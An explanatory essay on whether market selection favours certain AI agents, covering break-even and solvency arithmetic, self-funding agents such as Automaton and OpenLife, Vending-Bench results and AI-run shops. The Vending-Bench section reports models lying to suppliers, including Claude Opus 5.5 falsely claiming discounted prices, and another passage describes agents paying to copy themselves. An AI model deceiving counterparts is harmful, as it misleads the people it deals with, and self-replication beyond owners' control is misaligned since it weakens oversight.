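# Economic selection pressure on AI systems and whether it favours long-horizon objectives

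## How markets can select among AI systems

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. It plans a step, calls other software, reads the result and continues until the job is done, all of which costs money. Suppose two agents each charge £2 a batch to match a small company's invoices to its bank records, and each handles 1,000 batches a month. Agent A spends £1.40 a batch and makes £600 a month. Agent B spends £2.30 a batch and loses £300 a month. B's owner can shut it down, rewrite its instructions, raise the price or keep covering the loss. If B pays its bills from an account that nobody tops up, its suppliers decide what happens to it once the account is empty.

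Economic selection is a change in which AI systems are in use, caused by differences in how well they earn money, attract funding or spread by copying. It happens on a small scale when the owner of an unprofitable system shuts it down and the owner of a profitable one starts a second copy. People disagree about whether competition really removes systems that cannot cover their costs, and whether the systems that remain tend to work towards distant results or quick returns. The tools for analysing both questions come from evolutionary biology and from a debate about firms that has continued among economists since 1950.

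What separates A from B is operating cost, the cost of keeping a system running over a period. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, divide it into five items. B's £2.30 might consist of £1.20 for inference (the computing a model needs to produce its answers), 30p for external tools, 10p for servers and storage, 5p in transaction fees and 65p wasted on failed attempts. A's bill could match it except for 90p of inference and 5p of failures. An agent meets the break-even condition when its expected revenue over a period, E[R], at least equals its operating cost over the same period, C:

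E[R] ≥ C

Whether an agent passes a profitability test can depend on the period chosen for measuring profit. An agent that loses money every January and makes it back by March would pass a quarterly test despite failing a monthly one in January.

### What selection requires

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Lewontin (1970) described natural selection in terms general enough to use outside biology. A population evolves as long as three conditions hold: individuals differ from one another (variation), the different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential propagation), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). None of these conditions requires genes, and Lewontin pointed out that cultural inheritance would serve as well as Mendelian inheritance.

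Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that AI systems in the wider world will eventually meet the conditions for selection, which are variation, heredity and differential propagation. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small market designed to meet them. Twenty agents answer arithmetic problems. They all run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but vary in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for any answer. In one version of the market, a wrong answer costs 500. In another, every token (the word fragments in which a language model writes) costs 1. An agent whose balance drops below zero is removed, which supplies differential propagation. A language model then rewords the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors,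 and a new agent starts with the reworded copy, which supplies heredity.

Another version of the experiment shows why all the conditions matter. Pilgrim and colleagues removed two agents at random each round and chose the parents at random too. Prompts still differed and newcomers still inherited them, but earnings no longer affected which agents were removed or copied. Prompts can still drift in such a population, because a model that rewords instructions may tend to make them longer, for example. This drift changes the population without selection. Anyone who studies real AI products must also distinguish drift from selection, usually without a random version for comparison.

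*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) separates Darwinian evolution, meaning selection among existing variants of a model or agent, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later models or agents inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. Lamarckian inheritance is rare in biology, but it can occur among AI systems outside the laboratory. For example, if an agent has built up a file of notes on difficult invoices, its owner can give the file to every new copy.

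Markets can select among AI systems without any bankruptcies. Lewontin gave the example of two strains of bacteria in more broth than either can use. Neither starves, yet the strain that divides faster takes over. Suppose there are ten each of two kinds of profitable agent, and owners double the number of one kind every month and of the other every two months. After six months there are 640 of the faster-growing kind and 80 of the other, so the faster kind has gone from half the population to almost nine tenths without anyone shutting down an agent.

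Competition can be intense without any selection. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines selection pressures as forces that shape how systems evolve, and distinguishes them from competitive pressures, which may be present even where no adaptation is possible. For example, twenty identical agents in a price war face strong competitive pressure, but the population has the same makeup whichever of them closes. According to the paper, developers, consumers and regulators are among those who apply selection pressure, because their choices affect which models are adopted, which are banned and which spread. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) adds that people can apply this pressure very directly by deciding which systems receive computing resources, and predicts that humans will keep control of that decision at least at first.

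Lewontin restated his principles in 1985 as necessary and sufficient conditions. The chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* recommends reading that summary as a conditional claim that if the principles hold for a trait, we should expect that trait to evolve. Whether they hold for AI products on sale is then an empirical question.

### What survives and what disappears

The principles apply to anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits, so Lewontin could apply them to molecules, cells, organisms and whole populations. Because they are so general, a claim about selection means little without a specified unit of selection, the thing that survives or disappears. AI has at least four candidate units: an agent together with its instructions, a model, a line of models in which each version descends from an earlier one, and a firm.

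Suppose that agents A and B both run on a model called M. B is wasteful, so its owner shuts it down. A is profitable, so its owner starts twenty more copies for new clients. B's instructions are gone for good, but M now runs in twenty-one agents instead of two. Competition has eliminated a wasteful agent and also spread the model that agent ran on, so the outcome of selection depends on whether we count agents or models.

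The company that sells model M may not have minded agent B's failed attempts. They cost B's owner money, but those that used inference earned revenue for M's supplier, so something that harms an agent can benefit the company that makes its model. Lewontin described a biological parallel in the fungus *Aspergillus*. A mutant particle crowds out the normal one within a cell, but a cell left with only the mutant dies, so selection among particles works against selection among organisms.

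Terms from the philosophy of biology describe part of this selection process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes replicators, which produce copies of themselves, from interactors, which interact with their environment as a unit and so affect what gets copied. An agent at work is the interactor. Its prompt and its model's weights (the numbers learned in training) act as replicators, although people or other software do the copying. Customers deal with the agent as a whole, so a customer who cancels because of a clumsy prompt also takes business from a good model.

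Researchers differ in what they treat as the unit of selection, and this affects what their results can show. In the market that Pilgrim and colleagues built, every replacement runs on the same model, so only prompts can disappear and the results cannot show how selection acts among models. The units in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) are whole trained models and their lineages, which people copy, modify, deploy, distil into successors or abandon. On that view, training a single model is more like the growth of one organism than like evolution. Hammond and colleagues also compare training to growth, yet they call training by gradient descent (the repeated small adjustment of a model's weights to reduce its errors) the most salient selection pressure on today's systems. This is a different sense of "selection" from the economic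 one defined above, in which training supplies the variants and selection begins once finished systems can earn or fail to earn.

### Why survivors can look like profit-maximisers

The economic argument began as an attack on the textbook assumption that firms choose whatever maximises their profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that nobody can follow this rule under uncertainty. Each action has a range of possible outcomes that overlaps with those of its alternatives, and an action with a higher average outcome may also carry a greater risk of disaster, so the rule does not determine which action to take.

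Alchian therefore moved the explanation from the firm to the market. The market filters firms by the profit they actually realise, whatever they intended: "those who realize positive profits are the survivors; those who suffer losses disappear." In his illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving later, although no traveller planned anything. An onlooker might well credit the survivors with foresight.

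The prediction is about the make-up of the group, which can change even if no member does. If wages rise and every employer keeps the same workforce, firms that happen to use less labour will have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm will come to use less labour. The same reasoning applies to AI agents. If inference becomes more expensive, those that happen to use fewer tokens will last longer, whether or not the price appears in their instructions.

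Alchian named imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. Another economist, Sidney Winter, objected that this leaves transmission unexplained, since rivals can hardly learn from a success that was not deliberate. His objection applies less to software, because anyone who has a prompt or a set of weights can copy it exactly without knowing why it works.

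Milton Friedman took the argument further in 1953, using natural selection to defend the assumption that Alchian had attacked (Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). He argued that businesses that happen to act like profit-maximisers will prosper and expand, while others will lose resources and survive only with outside money. Economists may therefore eventually treat the surviving firms as if they maximised profit, much as one can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that the player solves equations. This is the core of the market selection hypothesis, the claim that only those who act as if they were rational, well-informed or profit-maximising survive competition.

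*Economy of Minds* (2026) contains a version of the "as if" argument for AI. Language-model agents hold their own wealth and bid against one another, and no agent ever changes its bid. An agent that keeps winning with a bid above its expected payoff loses wealth until it is insolvent, and another replaces it. The surviving bids therefore move towards the value of the work, as if someone had calculated it. The theorem behind this result assumes that the same situation keeps recurring and that payoffs are steady and bounded, which are strong assumptions for a real market.

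Alchian claimed less than Friedman. He argued that success need only be relative, because a race goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf." Agent A stays in business because it beats B. It might be possible to build an agent that does the same work for 80p, but if nobody has, A's survival doesn't show how far A is from the best design. Blume and Easley also stress that selection works only on the types already present. They report Stephen Enke's 1951 reply that where firms compete actively, only those that are close to the optimum, through luck or skill, will survive in the long run.

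Luck plays a larger part in market selection than it may seem. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. An AI agent that has been profitable for a year may be very good, or it may be a lucky survivor among many thousands that somebody started.

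The hypothesis also needs a way for losses to remove a firm from the market, and Blume and Easley describe two. A loss-making firm that funds itself from retained earnings, the profits it has kept instead of paying out, eventually uses them up. One that depends on investors loses their funding. Even with such a mechanism, profit-maximising firms may not survive. In the model in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999), a firm that maximises profit is certain to fail in finite time.

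### What "long-horizon" can mean

People call an AI system "long-horizon" in several senses, and a market could favour one of them without favouring the others.

The most common meaning of "long-horizon" concerns capability. A system's task horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with an eight-hour horizon at 50 per cent finishes about half of the jobs that take a skilled person a working day. Qu and colleagues cite a demonstration by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which agents produced a 100,000-line compiler for the programming language C with little human guidance. Completing such a very long task is evidence of a long task horizon, but not of anything else on this list, because the job involved no choice between money now and more money later and had no goal beyond a working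 compiler.

Patience here means willingness to give up a return now for a larger one later. Economists measure it with a discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to a payoff one period later compared with the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9 per week, £100 next week is worth £90 today, and £100 in two weeks is worth £81. A payoff of x after t weeks is worth x × δᵗ today, and the value of a stream of payoffs is the sum of those terms. Dutta and Radner define a firm's profit this way, as the expected sum of discounted payments to its investors.

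*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes a simulated labour market in which language-model agents choose between bidding for jobs, which bring immediate income, and training, which improves their later performance. To use invented figures, a week of training might cost an agent £100 in lost income and then earn it an extra £30 a week for the next five weeks.

| Discount factor per week | Value today of the extra income | Better choice |
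|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about £111 | train |
| 0.8 | about £81 | take the job |

The switch comes at a discount factor of roughly 0.87. An agent does not need to have this number programmed into it, since an observer can estimate it from the agent's choices. The estimate may be wrong, however, because an agent that turns down the training may have misjudged what it would bring. A discount factor also needs a stated period. £1,000 a year from now is worth about £4 today at a discount factor of 0.9 a week, and about £593 at 0.99 a week.

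A long-horizon objective is a goal about outcomes far in the future, beyond the current task. An agent can be patient without having one. For example, an agent told to earn as much as possible by December may train for weeks before it takes a job, yet have no goal that extends past December. Conversely, an agent whose goal is for a certain forest to still be standing in 2100 may spend its entire balance on the land if it comes up for sale this week, and go out of business within days.

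## How an AI agent covers its costs or is shut down

An agent that holds its own money and receives none from anyone else faces economic selection in its strictest form. It has to pay for every call to its model, and once its account is empty it stops, whatever its goals were. Most agents today are not in this position. Qu and colleagues place ordinary agents on the first of four levels, where a sponsor supplies the accounts, the computing power and the means of payment. An agent reaches the second level when it controls its own funds and meets the break-even condition. With operating cost split into its five items, the last of them the cost of failed attempts, the condition is:

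E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(servers) + C(fees) + C(retries)

Revenue alone is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent can cover its costs. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. It earned roughly 10 cents a post, so it broke even only if each post cost no more than that to write and publish. Qu and colleagues also point out that the field lacks good benchmarks that measure revenue and operating cost together, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent that completes its tasks could earn enough to pay for its own operation.

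An AI agent also incurs costs when it does nothing. In *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation where energy takes the place of money, an agent that sits out a day pays 10 units of energy, plus the cost of the tokens it used to make that decision.

### The solvency test

The break-even condition is about what an agent can expect to earn. Whether the agent is still running next month depends on its balance, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawCoin*, describe with a simple equation:

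Bₜ₊₁ = Bₜ + Rₜ − Cₜ

The next balance equals the current balance plus revenue minus operating cost. Ruin occurs when the balance first reaches zero and the agent has to stop.

Suppose an agent does 30 jobs a day at $2 each, which brings in $60. It spends $38 on inference, $6 on tools, $4 on a server, $2 on transaction fees and $7 on retries, for a total of $57, so it makes $3 a day. Then new agents enter the market and the price of a job falls by 10 per cent, to $1.80. Revenue drops to $54 while costs stay at $57, so the agent now loses $3 a day. If it has $90 in its account, it will last 30 days.

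The agent has become insolvent without getting any worse at its work. Its break-even price is still $1.90 a job, as it was before the new agents arrived. It could avoid being shut down by cutting its costs by a little over 5 per cent, for example by reducing its spending on retries from $7 a day to $4. Otherwise, it will run out of money in about 30 days. That estimate is based on averages, and because income fluctuates, a run of bad days could empty the account sooner.

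New agents can reduce what existing agents earn in several ways. They may underbid them, as agents do in some simulated labour markets. The mechanism is more direct in *The Energy Society*, where agents that solve the same job split the reward equally. Each extra successful agent reduces what the others receive, yet each still pays in full for its own attempt. A profitable agent may also push down prices for all the others by paying for copies of itself. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* describes an imagined scenario in which an agent that wastes few tokens builds up a surplus and uses it to pay for copies, and one of its descendants then wins more work by bidding below the usual rate.

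Cheaper inference may not rescue the struggling agent, even though inference is two thirds of its costs, because its rivals buy inference too. Suppose they do the same 30 jobs for $54 a day, of which $36 is inference, and competition keeps the price of a job at $1.80, where they just break even. If the price of inference then halves for everyone and, for simplicity, the cost of retries stays the same, the rivals' costs fall to $36 a day, and competition can push the price of a job down to $1.20.

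| | Before | Inference halves, job price stays at $1.80 | Inference halves, job price falls to $1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's daily revenue | $54 | $54 | $36 |
| Agent's daily cost | $57 | $38 | $38 |
| Daily result | −$3 | +$16 | −$2 |

If the job price stayed the same, the agent would do very well. Once the price falls along with rivals' costs, the agent loses money again, but its $90 lasts 45 days instead of 30. It can save money until the price falls, so its overall gain depends on how long that takes. It would also gain if lower prices attracted so many new customers that agents no longer had to compete for work.

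Li and colleagues use the term "execution capacity" for the amount of standard computational work that a balance can fund. Cheaper inference increases this capacity, so the agent's $90 now buys more work. But an agent that loses about 7 cents on every job gains nothing from affording more jobs.

The balance equation also shows that an agent can meet the break-even condition and still run out of money. Suppose the original agent earns $60 a day and spends $57, but its clients pay at the end of the month and its suppliers require immediate payment. If it starts with $90, it runs out of money on the second day, although it would have finished the month with $90 more than it started with.

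A large balance lets an agent survive losses for longer. If two otherwise identical agents each lose $3 a day, one with $90 lasts 30 days and one with $900 lasts 300. If the price of their work recovers after the first agent shuts down, the second may survive indefinitely. The solvency test therefore favours agents that started with more money as well as efficient ones, and an observer who looked only at the survivors might mistake one advantage for the other.

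### The growth test

An agent can also lose market share without losing money. Suppose two agents start with equal halves of a market and spend their surplus on expanding, one by 3 per cent a month and the other by 2 per cent. The slower agent's share falls to about 44 per cent after two years and 24 per cent after ten, although by then its business is almost eleven times its original size.

The standard mathematical description of this process is the replicator equation. If xᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to type i, and gᵢ is that type's growth rate, then

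dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)

where ḡ is the average growth rate across the population, weighted by share. A type gains share when it grows faster than the average and loses share when it grows more slowly. In the example, the average starts at 2.5 per cent a month, so the faster agent gains about a quarter of a percentage point of market share each month. As it comes to dominate the market, it pulls the average up towards its own growth rate and its gains shrink. After ten years they are down to about 0.18 points a month.

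Only the difference between the two agents' growth rates affects how their market shares change. If cheaper inference raised both agents' growth by two points, to 5 and 4 per cent a month, their shares would change at almost the same pace as before. If the agents were instead shrinking by 1 and 2 per cent a month, the first would steadily gain share while both shrank towards zero. An agent can therefore come first in the growth test and still fail the solvency test. The reverse is also possible, since the agent that grows by 2 per cent a month passes the solvency test while losing share to its faster-growing rival.

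Growth also depends on who keeps the surplus. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that copies itself: each copy keeps everything it earns in its own wallet, all the copies share one wallet with the developer, or each copy has a private wallet and transfers part of the surplus to the developer whenever the balance passes a threshold. They expect developers to prefer an arrangement that pays them, so copies that keep everything will probably not be the first to appear. Suppose the agent that could grow by 3 per cent a month gives half its surplus to its developer and so grows by only 1.5 per cent. If the less profitable agent reinvests everything, it will now overtake the more profitable one, so retained earnings can matter more than profit under the growth test.

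### Agents with their own wallets

Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source program from February 2026, is an attempt to apply both tests to agents outside a simulation. TBPN Digest (2026) reported that its creator, Sigil Wen, gave the agent a cryptocurrency wallet so that it could pay for servers, web domains and its own inference without a person approving each payment. The agent's goal is to earn enough to cover its own running costs.

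The program switches between four settings according to the agent's balance. With plenty of money, the agent uses a leading model. When money runs short, it switches to a cheaper model, wakes up less often and drops nonessential tasks. If the balance falls further, it uses as little inference as it can while looking for any source of income. At zero it stops. Switching to a cheaper model cuts the agent's costs but may not bring it closer to breaking even, since the cheaper model may fail at more jobs and so earn less.

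An Automaton with money to spare can copy itself. It sets up a new server, puts money in the copy's wallet, writes the copy's first instructions and leaves it to earn enough to cover its own costs. Conway Research expects selection to determine which lineages last. An Automaton's creator can also add funds with a command included in the software, so the Automaton faces a hard budget constraint only if its creator never does this.

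This is how the developer says the program should work, but no independent report of an Automaton covering its costs seems to exist. In *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, vmxd relays a user's figures from a project that the post doesn't name but describes with Automaton's slogan. In 14 days the agent completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on inference and earned nothing. It had been writing sales proposals that nobody had asked for and listing potential customers it did not have. The agent cost only $2.80 a day to run, but with no revenue it could not have covered its costs at any inference price above zero.

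A better-documented case is *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), in which a Japanese research team ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, using models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The agents began with a fixed balance of $600 and were to run until it was gone. None earned enough to keep going, and from 9 May the researchers supported them with $15 a day. In mid-June a stranger paid $5, a third of one day's allowance, for a book of essays that one of the agents, sami, had written and published. This was the first money an agent in the project had earned on its own.

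Early in the experiment, the program woke an agent every five minutes at a cost of a few cents each time, and most of its daily budget went on waking up at night and going back to sleep. A longer interval solved this, but lower costs could not make up for the lack of income. Masumori and colleagues attribute the lack of income partly to the agents, which were much worse at finding useful work for themselves than at doing work that someone had set them, and partly to the internet, where phone checks and tests designed to exclude software make it hard for an agent to earn anything.

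These figures come from the team that built the system, and they differ from the agent's own account. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a blog post by samiopenlife in the agent's name, gives a budget of $30 a day and an income of $50 from a single contract in the second week. The $2,370 total is exactly 79 times $30, so it looks like the daily budget multiplied by the number of days rather than a sum of actual bills. In both accounts, the agent's income would have paid for less than two days of operation.

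Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* gave a much more dramatic account, reporting that five of the agents had died and that sami had survived by supporting itself. The article relied on a single thread on X and warned readers to treat the details with care. The research paper contradicts this account, since all the agents depended on an allowance.

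### Simulated vending machines

Agents look much more capable of covering their costs when someone gives them a business with ready customers. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, simulates such a business in *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and one vending machine and tries to earn as much as it can over a simulated year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and keeps the machine stocked. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds.

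The machine's location costs $2 a day, and a run ends early if the agent fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. This is a lenient solvency test, because the starting $500 covers 250 days of fees, and an agent that never bought or sold anything would last until about day 261. An agent that survives the year may still have lost most of its $500.

Andon Labs scores the agents on their bank balance at the end of the year, and unsold stock counts for nothing. In its September 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best score, an average of $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year. The leading model therefore makes about a quarter of what seems possible, which illustrates Alchian's point that the winner of a competition need only be better than the other entrants.

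In a second version of the simulation, several agents run machines at the same location and compete for the same customers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results for three models in both versions.

| Model | Alone, average of six runs | Competing, average of four games | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
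| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All three models earned less when they had to compete, as did the agent with 30 jobs a day when new agents arrived. Unlike that agent, all three stayed far above zero on average. Grok also lost its lead over Opus when they had to compete, but four games are too few for the $164 gap between them to mean much.

These balances are simulated, but whoever runs the benchmark pays a real inference bill. At the model providers' prices, a year of the simulation costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. If the agents paid this bill from their balances and returned the initial $500, Astra would have about $14,205 left and Sol about $13,824, so Astra's lead would shrink from about $1,090 to about $380. This comparison is rough and may count inference twice. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*,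 an unsigned summary of the benchmark, the agents' instructions already include a charge of $100 per million output tokens, which the simulation may deduct from the balance.

Even so, the ranking depends on whether we count the fees. A vending machine that makes thousands of dollars a year can cover a bill of $810. If the business made $500 a year before fees, Sol would be profitable at these prices and Astra would not.

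Weaker models tend to fail in ordinary commercial ways. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. In one run it paid a supplier before receiving the order details, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. It also paid $2.40 a can for soda and $6 for energy drinks. Grok 4.3 finished with an average of $35, having lost nearly all its starting money. Andon Labs judges that the best models find good prices and keep working at the same rate all year.

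Newer versions do not always earn more. Claude Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, which averaged $11,182. The balance also does not show how an agent made its money. In one run, Opus 5.5 asked its supplier for a discount and did not get it, then told another supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices, which the second supplier matched. All three models in the table lied to suppliers, but Andon Labs never found Astra lying, and Astra earned the most.

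### Real shops

In Vending-Bench, sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Real customers can also argue, as Anthropic and Andon Labs found in Project Vend, when they put a Claude-based agent called Claudius in charge of a vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Claudius lost money at first, and the staff talked it into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), which drew on Anthropic's own account of the experiment.

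In December 2025, Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* let two agents run a kiosk in the newspaper's offices, one as shopkeeper and the other as its chief executive. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) notes that reporters also persuaded the shopkeeper to give away all its stock. An agent that scored higher in the simulation might still have failed here, because the simulation doesn't include an office full of people trying to get things for free.

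In these experiments the agents make the business decisions, but people still do much of the work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. The agents choose the stock, the suppliers and the prices. Andon Labs can help with ordering and restocking for a fee, so the accounts include at least part of the cost of human labour.

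In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses. It rented a café in Stockholm and gave an agent called Mona the lease, a budget and full authority to run it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives a favourable account of the first two weeks, but a busy café can still lose money, and two weeks is a short time to measure profit over.

Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells candles, books and games, is managed by a Claude-based agent called Luna and has two human employees. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. In April 2026 the shop had lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article based on reporting by Bloomberg. Luna calculated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even. Rent takes about $250 of that, leaving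 $250 for stock, wages and everything else. It is unclear whether the $500 includes the cost of running Luna.

Luna predicted a profit within three months. Its owners told KTVU (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*) that they thought this unlikely but hoped better models would eventually make the shop profitable. They plan to replace the model whenever a better one comes out. If they do, the shop could outlast several models, and if one failed, the owners would replace it without closing the business.

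In September, after the three months had passed, Slashdot relayed a local newspaper's report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. By then Andon Labs had committed to $270,000 in rent over three years, nearly three times the budget it had given Luna. Unless sales improve a great deal, the shop can stay open until its lease ends only if Andon Labs covers its losses.

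## Who pays when an AI system runs at a loss

Luna's shop in San Francisco stays open because Andon Labs pays the rent. Most AI systems in use today also have no balance of their own. Their owners collect the revenue, pay the bills and decide how long to accept a loss. A system can therefore fail the break-even condition for years and keep running if somebody covers the loss.

The economist János Kornai developed the terms "hard" and "soft" budget constraint while studying firms in socialist economies. A firm with a hard budget constraint has to stop when its money runs out. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) describes how the constraint softens when another institution, typically the state, pays for a firm's excess spending through subsidies, tax exemptions or easy loans. The more likely a firm thinks a rescue is, the softer its constraint.

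Outside money adds one term, F, to the balance equation:

Bₜ₊₁ = Bₜ + Rₜ − Cₜ + Fₜ

Under a hard constraint, F stays at zero however low the balance falls. The agent with $90 in its account loses $3 a day. If its owner adds another $90 with probability p each time the account is empty, the agent will last 30/(1 − p) days on average.

| Chance of a top-up | Expected life of the agent |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30 days |
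| 50% | 60 days |
| 90% | 300 days |
| 99% | 3,000 days, or about eight years |

The agent is equally unprofitable in every row, so its still running after two years would be evidence about its owner much more than about the agent.

Kornai also argues that a soft budget constraint makes firms respond less to prices. Alchian's prediction that agents using fewer tokens would survive a rise in the price of inference depends on wasteful agents running out of money. If investors pay for the waste, the price of inference can double without changing which agents are in use.

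### Where the money comes from

OpenAI depends on investors to cover its losses. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) relays figures from a company presentation seen by the *Financial Times*. OpenAI expects its revenue to grow from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, totalling $840 billion over the five years. It expects to spend about $856 billion on computing power and infrastructure alone, which is more than its total revenue for the period. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (2026) puts the other costs at $262 billion, which brings the shortfall to $278 billion. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and is on course to use it up by 2028.

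The computing bill in these forecasts covers training new models as well as running existing ones, so the forecasts don't show that OpenAI loses money each time somebody uses one of its models. A company could make a profit on every model it sells and still need investors' money because the next model costs so much more.

Meta pays for its AI agent, Muse, out of advertising revenue. Muse launched in September 2026 and shops for its users and handles their email and calendars. Most people use it for free. AdExchanger's *Meta Grows Revenue 26% Despite Massive Muse Operating Costs* reports that more than 10 million people have set up an agent and about a quarter of them use it on any given day. Meta has not disclosed what Muse costs to run. *Big tech wants everyone to use an AI agent*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times, cites an estimate by the benchmarking company Vals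 AI that a heavy, regular user of the free version could cost Meta more than $50 a month.

Meta earned $63.1 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026. If a quarter of account holders cost $50 a month each and the rest cost nothing, that revenue would cover three months of costs for about 1.7 billion account holders.

| | Cost per quarter | Share of advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|
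| 10 million accounts | $0.375 billion | 0.6% |
| 1 billion accounts | $37.5 billion | 59% |
| 1 billion accounts, each costing a tenth as much | $3.75 billion | 6% |

Meta can easily afford to lose money on ten million users, but at today's costs it could hardly afford the billion it is building capacity for. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told investors in October that he expected Muse's cost efficiency to improve more than tenfold within a year, and that this would make Muse profitable once its revenue had grown. According to Asianet Newsable's *Meta's Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*, the revenue would come from fees that businesses pay on purchases and from subscriptions for heavier use. A tenfold improvement would cut the annual cost of a heavy user from $600 to $60. That looks manageable, since Meta already earns several hundred dollars a year from the average American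 user of its apps, though competition may reduce the gain if rivals make the same savings.

Meta (2026) reported that it spent $2.12 billion more than it took in during the third quarter, mostly because of investment in data centres and equipment. It also reported holding $82.45 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover a shortfall of that size every quarter for almost ten years.

Governments can cover losses too, for example by paying for a model in a language that has too few speakers to attract a commercial developer. In *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, Guriev explains why officials who supervise a failing state firm tend to keep it open. Selling it would mean recognising the loss and admitting their own failure, so they gamble on a recovery instead, and their support gives the firm an advantage over private competitors. Guriev writes about state-owned enterprises,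 but a manager who championed a loss-making AI product inside a large company may face the same temptation.

Funders may go on paying even when they have no reputation to protect. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) compares soft budgets with other commitment problems, in which people want to bind themselves in advance to something they won't want to do later. For example, a project might cost $10 million and then turn out to need another $6 million before it can bring in $8 million. No funder who knew this at the start would pay $16 million to get $8 million. But once the first $10 million is gone, spending $6 million to get $8 million is a good deal. The project's managers know this, so they will find a threat to cut off the money hard to believe. Luna's lease may work in the same way. If Andon Labs can't get out of it, the rent is due whether or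 not the shop opens, so staying open makes sense as long as sales cover all the other costs.

Some owners don't need their AI systems to earn revenue. The OpenLife researchers gave their agents $15 a day because they wanted to see what the agents would do, and an agent that went bankrupt in the first month would have produced less data.

### Limits on agents that cost too much

An always-on agent can keep working after its user closes the app, so it needs much more computing power than a chatbot that answers one question at a time. In autumn 2026, most companies offering such agents restricted who could use them.

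| Agent | Company | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | Meta | free in the US and Canada, with paid plans for heavier use |
| Instinct's agent | Instinct | free, by invitation only |
| Claude Duet | Anthropic | plans from $20 a month |
| Grok Bot | SpaceX | plans from $30 a month |
| Dots | OpenAI | plans from $100 a month |
| Gemini Spark | Google | Google's more expensive AI plans |

A company that charges a fixed monthly fee can still lose money on heavy users, because its costs rise with use. If an hour of an agent's work costs the company 50 cents, a $30 subscription covers 60 hours. A subscriber who leaves the agent running for 200 hours costs the company $100, and this is easy to do when the agent works in the background. The company can raise the price, switch to a cheaper model or cap the hours. OpenAI is working on running Dots on a smaller model called Terra so that more people can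 use it.

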